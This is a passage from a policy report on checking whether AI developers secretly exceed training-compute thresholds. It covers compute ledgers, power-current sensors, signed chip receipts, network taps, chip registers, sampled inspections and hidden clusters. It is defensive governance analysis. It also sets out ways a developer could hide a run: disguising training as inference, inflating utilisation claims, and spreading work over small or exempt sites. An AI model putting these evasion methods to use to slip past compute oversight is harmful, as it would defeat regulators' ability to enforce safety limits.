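Even the result for the American thresholds is fragile. The 6% is a share of chip time, and a hidden run might use that time more efficiently than the average job. At 60% utilisation, it would reach 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP. The peak rate of chips like the H100 also roughly doubles when they calculate with 8-bit numbers. A careful verifier would therefore convert the remainder into FLOP at the highest plausible rate.

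If the developer says its chips were idle for 7% of the year and nobody checks, that time is also unaccounted for. The real remainder is then 13%, which could have been used for 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP of computation.

Frequent checks would help somewhat. Over four months, about as long as large runs usually last, a 6% remainder is only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. To use the whole year's remainder under frequent checks, the developer would have to train on 6,000 chips all year. But if the verifier checks only annual totals, the developer could use the same 6% by running the entire cluster for 22 days.

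### A ledger for AI companies

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed recent proposal for such accounts. Dean and Larsen work with the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI. Under their proposal, each company would regularly publish how it divides its computation between uses, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

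The company would first build a database of all the computation it uses, measured in chip-hours. Every entry would give the type of chip, the time window and the person or account responsible. For each research job, the company would also record the code, the datasets and any other jobs or AI agents that it started. When a model answers customers or staff, the company would record the model, the number of tokens and, unless an agreement forbids it, a transcript. For customers' requests, it would also record whether the exchange is used in training.

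Next, the company would convert the hours of different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. AI systems and people would then sort the work by whether it makes models more capable. The company would also estimate idle time, including spare machines, breakdowns and new racks that haven't started work. In one illustrative disclosure, 64% of computation goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers, while 7% is idle.

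Dean and Larsen imagine a disclosure every two weeks that would explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. These would be chosen at random, with probability proportional to the computation they used, so a large project with a misleading label would have a good chance of being selected.

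Larsen and Dean (2026) don't think this basic version would withstand a company with a strong motive to cheat. They argue that with additional auditing measures, the error could stay at about 6% even under such pressure. This figure is a forecast for a proposed audit, so it is much weaker evidence than an error rate measured by auditors who had searched for deliberately hidden work. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

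The 6% figure was also meant for a slightly different purpose, which was to measure the share of computation that goes to capabilities research, with a possible cap of 15%. If the 6% means a share of all computation, a company that reported 15% might really be at 21%. That would be a serious overshoot, but the cap would still have slowed the company down. Under a FLOP threshold, however, a single run hidden within the error would be a complete violation.

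Still, the database could be very useful for finding undeclared runs. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, so an auditor could search for undeclared groups of connected jobs above that size and ask the developer why it hadn't declared them. Training C took about 28 million H100-hours. The records of code, datasets and linked jobs would help the auditor piece together a run that the developer had logged as many small jobs. To hide C, the developer would have to falsify its internal records, which is riskier than leaving a model off a form.

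But the developer writes the database, so the auditor needs other evidence. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) adds that the auditor must rule out hidden computation beyond what it can observe.

### Where the sum can go wrong

Utilisation is the largest source of uncertainty for declared training runs. Model A took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes 13.9 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation but only 9.3 million at 60%. A developer that claimed 40% and achieved 60% would have 4.6 million hours left over, enough for another 10^25 FLOP.

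Baker and colleagues suggest giving the developer credit only for the time that an efficient company would have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × best achievable utilisation)

This removes the hiding place, but it also creates false alarms. An honest developer that managed only 40% would be unable to explain a third of the time A really took. Baker and colleagues would base the estimate on what similar clusters have achieved in practice, and the verifier could also help inefficient developers improve. Between rival states, that help would mean handing over technology, which may be politically difficult.

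Recomputation, the repeating of work to save memory, causes a similar problem. The repeated operations are real but don't belong in the declared total, so a developer could blame hidden work on them. Baker and colleagues' second method estimates how many operations the hardware performed and limits how much repetition the verifier will accept:

operations explained = declared FLOP × allowed ratio of hardware operations to model operations

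The strictest ratio is 1, which allows no repetition and would make training less efficient. There is normally no repetition when a finished model answers users, so a ratio of 1 would not make that work less efficient.

The verifier would have to estimate how many operations the hardware performed by multiplying its electricity use by the number of operations per unit of energy. That ratio changes with the number format, the temperature, the clock speed and how much data moves through memory, so the same reading might fit a large amount of one kind of work or a smaller amount of another. Baker and colleagues would require the developer to produce the results of one of these possible workloads.

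Even small physical effects matter in a large cluster. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. On 100,000 chips, 1% of a year's capacity is 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, so even an error that small could hide a run above the European threshold.

Double counting is easier to prevent. A developer might enter the same job under two project names, by accident or on purpose, and so account for twice as many chip-hours as the job used. If every entry lists specific chips and times, the developer can't count the same chip-hour twice. When checking declared runs, the verifier also has to make sure that the developer didn't declare one piece of work as two separate results.

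Some of the work won't involve AI at all. The same chips can run weather models and other simulations, and no proof of training applies to those. For such jobs, Baker and colleagues list several options:

- The developer could move the work to ordinary processors.
- The verifier could inspect the code openly if it isn't sensitive.
- Researchers could develop a way of re-running samples of each common type of job.
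- For a few tasks, such as cryptocurrency mining, the output itself is nearly conclusive evidence of the work.

A verifier can also check whether a declared job is plausible for the company that ran it. If an AI company claims to have spent $1 billion on computation for weather forecasting, the verifier should question it further.

Training described as inference is probably the hardest error to rule out. Serving customers occupies a large share of an AI company's chips, and demand varies from hour to hour. If serving takes half of the chip time on our 100,000 chips, and the developer can do it with 10% less hardware than the verifier assumes, then 5% of total capacity, or 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, could go to unreported training. Reinforcement learning also makes the label ambiguous, because the model's practice attempts are physically inference but belong to a training run.

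### Reading the power supply

Baker and colleagues' third method is to check whether each chip's physical behavior matches the declared work. Electricity use is the obvious thing to measure, because the verifier can clamp a sensor around a cable without relying on the developer's software.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. The weight update at the end of each training step was particularly easy to recognise. They also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference. Detection of one kind of disguised fine-tuning fell to between 48% and 88%, but a separate test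 for weight updates raised it to at least 98%.

A classifier of this kind looks for anything that resembles training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the reverse, which suits accounting better. The software learned only what the declared work looked like, including idle time, and flagged anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training among normal inference, the software detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

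It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One event is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips departing from their declared work together, as they would in a large run. Kimpson's experiment used a single chip, so it couldn't test this.

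The method depends heavily on the reference recordings. If the verifier forgets to record some of the permitted work, the system raises false alarms. In one test where the recordings left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But if the operator trains a model while the verifier is making the recordings, the system can learn to treat training as normal and then raise no alarm when it happens again. Testing the system on known training exposes some of these failures but not all.

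A single power meter for the whole building would take much less equipment than a sensor on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed one that detects training by its pattern of power use. Chips working together calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, roughly once a second. In simulations, their software detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, using a meter that took at least two readings a second.

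They tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the software still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small experiments, the developer also needed 93–267% more computation to train a disguised model to the same standard. If the same increase applied to large models, a hidden run of 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP would achieve only as much as about 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training.

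These results are promising, but they concern a building used mainly for training. The simulated run drew 90% of the power used for AI work, and smaller training jobs continued in the background whether or not it was present. Our hidden run would use perhaps 6% of a cluster, so it would look more like one of those background jobs. The data were also synthetic, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other equipment with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm.

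Even a simple power meter could show whether chips were idle, because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. Baker and colleagues propose putting one on the power unit that feeds each server and using seals, cameras and inspections to look for tampering, extra cables and unmetered generators. The developer could then no longer pass off a month of training as maintenance.

### Receipts from the chips

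Power readings let a verifier infer what a chip did, with some error. A monitor attached to the chip could count operations directly, which would remove most of the doubt about utilisation. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), the sealed-chip design by Petrie and colleagues, uses signed receipts for this purpose.

Receipts also help with labels, because they would show whether a job's results fed into a new set of weights. Practice attempts in reinforcement learning would therefore appear in the history of the model they trained. Baker and colleagues expect that methods built into the chips will eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

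Chips already have counters for power, memory use and activity, and software can classify a chip's work from these alone. Kimpson and colleagues report that researchers reached 98.2% accuracy this way, but only 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads. However, the developer controls the machines that report the readings. If the chip signed the readings, they would be harder to falsify, but such security features have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that Intel counted in 2024 across its own and its rival AMD's technologies for this purpose.

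A newer problem is establishing which machine a signature comes from. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on a protocol that lets a user confirm that a distant server is running genuine, unmodified software. An attacker could redirect the connection to a compromised machine without the user noticing, and none of the seven fixes the researchers tested prevented this. Accounting also depends on knowing which chip did the work, so a designer of receipts would have to rule out the same kind of substitution. The flaw doesn't directly break receipts, because it affects connections.

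### Network taps and re-running

The June 2026 design for proving a training run put taps on the cables used by that run. Taps on every cable between the servers in a data centre could reveal traffic that no declared work explains. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, develops this idea for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The design is for rival states, and it works roughly like this:

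1. The taps compute a signed hash of everything that passes through them. The verifier receives the hashes, and the developer keeps the data.
2. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the matching data.
3. The developer loads the data into an isolated group of computers, which repeats the declared work and compares the results with the record.
4. Only an answer in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand leaves the isolated computers.

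Random selection means the verifier has to re-run only a small share of the records. If it re-ran one in a million, a developer that falsified three million records would escape with probability (1 − 10^-6)^(3,000,000), or about 5%. Three million might be a small fraction of the records a busy service produces. Cankaya also assumes that states want to cheat secretly, so the risk of being caught even once would deter them if the consequences were serious.

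Re-running works only if the same question to the same model gives the same answer. Rounding differences can change one word of the answer and then everything after it, so developers need repeatable software or a record detailed enough to reproduce the answer. Repeatable software reportedly slows some systems already in use only slightly, and one company puts the slowdown at about 5%. A faulty chip could still cause a mismatch. Cankaya worries that cheats could use this as an excuse, and that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. The proposed answer is to measure the normal rate of faults and agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches beyond that rate.

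Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace the re-running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for proving that a particular model produced a particular response. Such a proof would stop a developer from claiming chip time for answers its model never gave, but it wouldn't show what the chips did between answers.

Taps have a similar limit, because they only record traffic and a chip can work without sending any. Training on thousands of chips needs constant communication, but much of it takes place inside servers, where ordinary taps can't reach. Baker and colleagues say that tapping every link between chips would require new versions of the hardware beside the chips. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the verifier also needs some access to the keys. Cankaya therefore adds resource accounting and wiping the chips'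 memory as defences.

Cankaya goes further than most supporters of accounting and says that totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of computation used for inference, are too coarse to stop covert development. Cankaya wants the system to identify every pass of data through a model, including which chips ran it and when. That seems right for an agreement that bans certain uses of AI. A good total would mostly be enough for a law with a FLOP threshold, and requiring the more detailed records could delay the law for years.

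### Groups of chips with slow links

Another approach would limit the data rate of links between chips, making the remaining chip-hours harder to use for training. Chips that train a model together have to exchange their adjustments to the weights. For a model with a trillion parameters, a full set of adjustments at one byte each is a terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to send once over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second. Text needs far less capacity, so the same link could carry 2.5 million tokens a second at about four bytes each.

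A company could therefore divide its inference chips into racks joined only by slow links. A rack of 72 chips like the H100 does about 9 × 10^23 FLOP a year at 40% utilisation, so it would take 11 years to reach the European threshold alone. With chips five times as fast, it would still take more than two years. The verifier could then accept more unaccounted chip-hours, provided they were scattered across separate racks and couldn't have contributed to one run.

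Some training methods communicate much less often, which weakens this defence. Developers have already trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 20 separate groups of machines that exchanged compressed updates only occasionally. A rough calculation suggests that training a trillion-parameter model this way over such slow links would take about ten times as long. That delay is useful but falls well short of making training impossible. Video also needs much faster links than text does.

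Regular memory wipes would limit how much training a rack could accumulate on its own between exchanges. But in a first test, a verifiable wipe of one rack took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched.

Restrictions like these suit chips that should only run finished models. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) notes growing interest in such checks, partly because they could support a global pause on training, but warns against relying on them alone. Current laws allow training, so a regulator can't apply these restrictions to all of a developer's chips. It could still apply them to the chips that serve customers and monitor the rest most closely.

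### What exists today

| Tool | What it would add to the accounts | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current sensor on a chip | Whether the chip is doing the declared work | Tested on single chips by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson |
| Power meter for a building | Whether a large training run dominates | Software tested on simulated data by Kimpson and colleagues |
| Signed receipts (FlexHEG) | A count of operations and the history of each model | Design |
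| Network taps with re-running | Whether declared work explains the traffic | Design by Cankaya, intended for existing components |
| Proofs of inference | Whether a declared model produced an answer | Early system from Anthropic |
| Slow links between racks | A limit on how much scattered chip time can add up to | Proposal |
| Company-wide database and audit | A list of all declared work and idle time | Proposal by Dean and Larsen |

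The sensors are the most developed of these tools, but scaling them from one chip to 100,000 is a big step. Nobody has shown that these tools together can bring the remainder on a large working cluster below 8%, let alone 0.8%. Baker and colleagues recommend sensors and taps mainly for rules under which a relatively small undeclared share is tolerable.

### Secrets and costs

Companies have good reasons to dislike these measures. The database would hold code, details of training data and customers' conversations. A sensor might secretly transmit information or damage the equipment. The computers that re-run a model need its weights.

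Baker and colleagues propose simple, open sensor designs that both sides examine. The developer could take apart a random sample of the sensors and stop them from connecting to the internet. Cankaya would keep all confidential data inside the building, and assumes that neither side trusts the other's chips. Both also favour strict limits on how much information can leave the computers that analyse the evidence.

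Those limits protect model weights better than short secrets. At one kilobit a second, copying a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years, while a 2,000-character page of notes on a new training method would take 16 seconds. Restricting the output to a few agreed answers and letting the developer inspect them would reduce this risk, but would make unexpected findings harder to follow up. A power meter for a whole building reveals much less, which is one reason to start with one even though it is less precise.

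The cost depends on the method. Cankaya thinks the monitoring equipment has to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At $30,000 per H100, the chips in our example cost $3 billion, so the equipment would have to cost less than $300 million, and ideally less than $30 million. Baker and colleagues point out that one sensor per chip would mean making and installing millions of devices worldwide. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Replacing insecure chips would cost far more, about $120 billion for four million H100s.

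Whether these sums are reasonable depends on the alternative. David (in Somerville) (2026), writing as a non-expert, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the verification tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them reopen. A 10% surcharge is cheap compared with leaving a data centre idle. Companies subject only to the present threshold laws face no such shutdown, so they would pay the surcharge without this benefit.

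## Chip registers, inspections and hidden clusters

Compute accounting would miss model C if the developer had trained it on chips that weren't on the verifier's list. To rule that out, the verifier needs a list compiled by someone other than the developer, and a way to look for chips missing from it.

### What a register would record

Shavit proposes a directory that links every AI chip's unique number to its owner. Owners would report sales and breakages, and inspectors would investigate if a company claimed to have lost many chips at once. To be useful for accounting, the directory would also need to record each chip's type, which determines its peak rate, and the site that houses it.

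A register is possible because very few factories can make these chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could produce chips at the 14-nanometre level or finer, which efficient training requires. Inspectors could count the chips these plants make and put cameras on the most important machines. A secret plant would need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and governments could track those. The next stage is harder to watch, because many more firms cut up the finished wafers and package the chips. Shavit proposes recording every transfer, so that if a batch disappeared, the last holder would have to account for it.

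Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the capacity delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. An American register alone would therefore cover most of the world's capacity, and five companies would file most of the entries. But these companies rent out many of their chips, so a list of owners wouldn't show who is using them.

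A register that started with new chips could still cover most computing capacity quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continued, chips sold after the register began would make up about 84% of all capacity after two years and 94% after three. These percentages are a little misleading, though, because a compute threshold is a fixed number of operations, and the unregistered older chips that hadn't worn out could do as much computation as before.

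### What exists in 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom in April. All three relied on figures that companies reported themselves, and none had an independent technical way to check that developers had disclosed all the relevant runs.

The American government has a reason to care where chips go, because its export controls of October 2022 and October 2023 restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. But these rules mostly govern the sale. Ansari points out that the rules themselves provide no way to check who is using a chip afterwards, detect its diversion through a third country, or stop a barred company from renting the same capacity. Smuggling would also make a register inaccurate, because the first sale can look ordinary and the register then lists an owner who no longer has the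 chips.

Somebody therefore has to check where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech method and a high-tech one. In the low-tech one, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This could start immediately if the owners let the inspectors in.

In the high-tech version, each chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the verifier measures how long the answers take. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signal goes there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A developer can make a chip look further away by delaying its answer, but can't make the signal travel faster. The check reveals only a rough location, which owners may prefer to a visit. But the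 chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before states could rely on this check.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the best public count of AI chips, is a set of estimates based on company accounts, analysts and press reports. It covers five chip designers that together account for the large majority of capacity. Most of the individual estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's chips. The count doesn't subtract retired chips.

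Capacity is easier to compare in H100-equivalents. In one quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* counts as 2 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. The other 4 million were presumably on their way to data centres or waiting to be installed. A register would have to track chips before they are installed.

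By July 2026 the world's deployed total may have reached the equivalent of 44 million H100s. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of more than 60 very large sites, working or under construction, with capacity equal to about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed total. These figures imply the 44 million, which looks a bit high for July. Extending the sales figures at a growth rate of 2.5 times a year gives about 32 million by the middle of 2026 and 50 million by the end of it.

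Suppose the total is 44 million H100-equivalents and a register covers 99.99% of them. The missing 0.01% is 4,400 H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 66 days at 40% utilisation.

### Opening a random sample of chips

A register lists the chips a developer has but not what they were used for. In Shavit's 2023 system, chips store digests of the model weights at random moments, and inspectors can find out what the chips did by examining a random sample of them. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew when the next digest was due could swap in other weights just beforehand.

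An inspector first checks that the chip's serial number is the one requested, which also shows that the developer hasn't secretly resold the chip. The inspector then reads the stored digests, which the developer must match to declared runs, and finally looks for signs of tampering. The inspection can happen in the data centre or, if the developer doesn't want inspectors inside, at a neutral site.

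Shavit calculates how many chips the inspectors have to open:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (T_m ÷ T)

where q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each inspection period | 4.9 (the result) |
| p | Chance of catching the run | 90% |
| q | Chance that one inspected chip gives the run away | 3.8% |
| H | Size of the run | 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP |
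| a | Peak computation of one chip in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP (an H100) |
| C | Chips the developer owns | 100,000 |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| T_m | Length of an inspection period | 30 days |
| f | Digests per chip per day | 0.1 |

In the example, a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP needs at least H ÷ (a × T) ≈ 4,030 chips for a year, so a randomly chosen chip has a 4.03% chance of having taken part. A chip that stores a digest every ten days on average has a 95% chance of storing at least one in a month. Multiplying the two gives q ≈ 3.8%. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, the inspectors need

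ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.038) ≈ 59 inspections a year,

which appears as 60 in Shavit's table after rounding up. That is about five a month, for a company with 100,000 chips.

When q is small, the formula comes close to a simpler one:

inspections per year ≈ 2.4 × (peak yearly capacity of all the chips ÷ H)

The number of inspections needed is proportional to the developer's capacity and inversely proportional to the size of the run. Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% only doubles that number, to about 118. Running the job for longer on fewer chips gives the developer an advantage of under 5%, according to Shavit, because each of those chips then faces more rounds of inspection.

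The formula assumes that the developer runs every chip at its full 16-bit peak rate. At 40% utilisation, the run would occupy two and a half times as many chips, and 23 inspections would be enough. With 8-bit numbers, which roughly double the peak rate, a perfectly efficient developer would need about half as many chips as the formula assumes, and inspectors would have to make about 120 inspections, which is still a small number.

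A digest from early in a run proves little, because the developer can hand over an honest record up to that point and claim that the run stopped there. Shavit therefore counts only digests from the second half of a run, and promises to catch only runs that continue to at least 2H. The 60 inspections in the example would probably catch a run of 2.54 × 10^26 FLOP. Catching runs that reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP requires setting H to 5 × 10^25, which raises the number of inspections to 152.

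Taking the digests could be a greater burden than the inspections. Chips that train a model together work in step, so when one stops to copy its memory, the others may have to wait. If each of 4,030 chips took a digest every ten days, the run would pause about every three and a half minutes. A run on 100,000 chips would pause 10,000 times a day, and if each pause lasted a second, it would lose almost 12% of its time. Taking digests a tenth as often would reduce that loss to about 1% but raise the number of inspections in the example from 60 to 220. For a large company, the time saved seems worth the extra inspections.

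The same inspections can show whether registered chips are missing. Suppose a developer has moved 1,000 of its 100,000 registered chips to a secret site. If inspectors ask to see 60 chips at random, they have a 45% chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. With 300 chips, the chance is 95%. This method can't reveal chips that were never registered, because inspectors choose from the register.

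### How many inspectors the world would need

Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, perhaps at the direction of one government, and each company's share might be too small to find. Shavit proposes treating all the chips in the world as if they belonged to one developer and sampling from the total.

For a run of about 10^25 FLOP, Shavit estimated that roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year would be needed, assuming 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year (four or five each working day), that would take about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021, so the scheme looked manageable by comparison.

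The number of inspections depends on total capacity, and Shavit's 10 million fast chips are equivalent to 30 million H100s. For a stock of 44 million H100-equivalents, the same calculation gives about 343,000 inspections and 343 inspectors. Uncertainty about the stock changes these figures only moderately, since a stock of 32 to 50 million would require 250,000 to 390,000 inspections. A careful agency would double these figures to allow for the gap between H and 2H. It would also select faster chips for inspection more often, in proportion to their capacity, because a developer could fit the same run onto fewer of them.

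An agency of 343 inspectors would still be small for an industry this size. The bigger concern is growth. If the chip stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, the agency would need about 860 inspectors after one year and over 2,100 after two. To avoid hiring that many, regulators would have to raise the threshold or have each inspector check more chips.

The scheme also needs chips that log their own activity in a way owners can't easily falsify. Ansari considers a related feature, a secure counter of operations built into the chip, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. If logging took as long and work began today, it would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

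### The chips that don't count

Shavit admits the guarantee leaves out exempt chips, such as those that run climate models. Universities and small research groups might also need exemptions, because the burden could be too heavy for them. Shavit hopes governments could persuade developers to include more of their chips over time.

Even a small exemption can hide a large training run. If a developer with 100,000 H100s may exempt 1% of them for weather simulations, those 1,000 chips can reach 10^25 FLOP in 289 days at 40% utilisation. Inspecting more of the other 99,000 chips would not reveal this run. The electrical current sensors tested by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp might help, because a verifier that can recognise training from a chip's power supply has less need to exempt chips that do other work.

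### Looking for unregistered clusters

A verifier can't randomly sample chips that aren't on a list, and has to find them by looking for what a cluster needs and gives off. How visible these signs are depends on the cluster's size.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power demand of 15 million H100-equivalents at over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.67 kilowatts each. If that is for the chips alone, as in Epoch AI's usual power figures, the whole data centre draws roughly twice as much, because servers, networks and cooling need power too. At 40% utilisation, a hidden cluster would then look like this:

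| Undeclared run | Time taken | H100-equivalents | Power for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 100 days | 28,900 | 39 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | One year | 7,900 | 11 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 100 days | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | One year | 790 | 1 megawatt |

A new 39-megawatt customer is hard for an electricity company to overlook, but a one-megawatt customer is much less conspicuous, since plenty of hospitals and factories use more. Power records are therefore good evidence against a very large hidden cluster but poor evidence against a small one. Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. The methods that recognise training by how its power use fluctuates need a meter on the building, so the verifier must already suspect that building. A site with its own generators might not appear in the electricity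 company's records.

Satellite images don't depend on anyone's records. They can show a large building under construction, with its cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. Archived images are useful too, as the IAEA found in North Korea. But a picture of a roof doesn't show whether the building holds AI chips or ordinary servers, and a few megawatts of computing fit inside an unremarkable warehouse. Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement, less robust than their main methods.

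The 60-odd sites in Epoch AI's survey of the largest data centres hold about 27% of the world's capacity, so nearly three quarters is somewhere else. Most of that isn't secret, and a government with inspectors could presumably locate much of it. But most of the unfamiliar data centres a verifier found would be lawful, so a hidden cluster would still be hard to pick out.

Purchase records are the most precise of these sources, because they give the type and number of chips. At $30,000 each, 2,900 H100s cost $87 million, and a purchase of that size involves a seller, a carrier and probably a bank, each of which keeps its own records. The buyer can falsify its own records much more easily than theirs. Chips get harder to trace with each resale, particularly when they go to another country that doesn't share records.

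The records have to cover individual chips. National sales totals are no help, since 2,900 chips are less than 0.01% of 44 million and the estimates are far less accurate than that. With records for each chip, a verifier could compare purchases with what it knows about buildings. Purchased chips that aren't at any known site would deserve investigation, as would a site that draws a lot of power but has no registered chips.

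Scher and Thiergart recommend watching both chips and data centres but expect tracking chips to be more reliable, because the chip supply chain is narrow, covert data centres may be hard to detect, and chips are closer to the activity governments want to regulate. They also point out that a developer may not need one large data centre.

### Training spread over small sites

If several sites can train one model together, the developer can replace a conspicuous cluster with several ordinary ones. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 28,900 H100s, which would fit into six sites of 5,000 chips at under 7 megawatts each, or 29 sites of 1,000 chips at 1.3 megawatts each. The developer would probably need more chips than this because the links between sites are slower, but the earlier example of 20 separate groups of machines shows that such training is possible.

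Scher and Thiergart expect that anyone who broke an international ban on large runs would choose highly distributed training, and that inspectors might therefore have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Exempting sites below a certain size would save effort, but 5,000 chips is too high a cutoff, because a site of that size can pass the European threshold by itself in 58 days.

Power meters and satellites are much less useful for finding small sites. A register does better, because 28,900 chips would be missing from it whether they were in one building or 29. Shavit's sampling has the same advantage, because the inspectors' chance of finding a chip that took part in the run doesn't depend on where the chip was.

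That holds only for chips on the register. Shavit would leave out consumer graphics cards, such as the RTX 4090, because monitoring people's own machines would be far too intrusive. These cards exchange data at about 64 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for an H100, which makes large-scale training on them slow and expensive. Shavit suggests that if better methods removed that obstacle, governments could monitor data centres directly or regulate the high-capacity switches that would connect the cards.

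### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), these included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had taken considerably less. AI companies usually keep such figures secret.

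The same day, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pre-training loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pre-training loss measures how well the company's models predict text before reinforcement learning. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) attributes the 10^26 figure to Kaplan's article and says McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training.

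If Anthropic counts computation the way California does, most of its 2026 models fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model, though they could still exceed the European threshold. McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 alone would miss capable models, and said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently.

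The figure comes from a developer's statement about its own runs. Outsiders had guessed differently. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, had put the initial training of one family of Claude models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP and is now considering about a quarter of that. Even when a model is on sale and its developer is known, an informed observer can evidently misjudge its training compute by enough to put it on the wrong side of a threshold.

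backslashN regards the news as bad for international agreements that rely on verifying computation, since a secret project might need fewer chips than people had assumed. Nesov's answer is that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities require. McCandlish spoke of most models, and Nesov thinks the strongest ones probably took more than 10^26. That is a fair point about today's best models, but it may not hold for long. If better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of capability, a threshold meant to capture that capability has to come down.

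Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 multiplies the number of inspections by ten. With H set at the threshold, inspectors would have to open 764 chips a year at a developer with 100,000 H100s, up from 76. That is about 15 a week, which a company with $3 billion worth of chips can cope with. Worldwide, the number of chips opened each year would rise from about 34,000 to 343,000, and the number of inspectors from 34 to 343. The lower threshold matters much more for hidden clusters, because the verifier would have to notice a site that draws 4 megawatts rather than 39.

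### The detection floor

Shavit observes that chips outside the system limit how far a verifier can lower the detection floor. A developer could split one run across monitored, exempt and hidden chips, so a cautious verifier calculates the floor by adding up the computation that could go unnoticed in each group.

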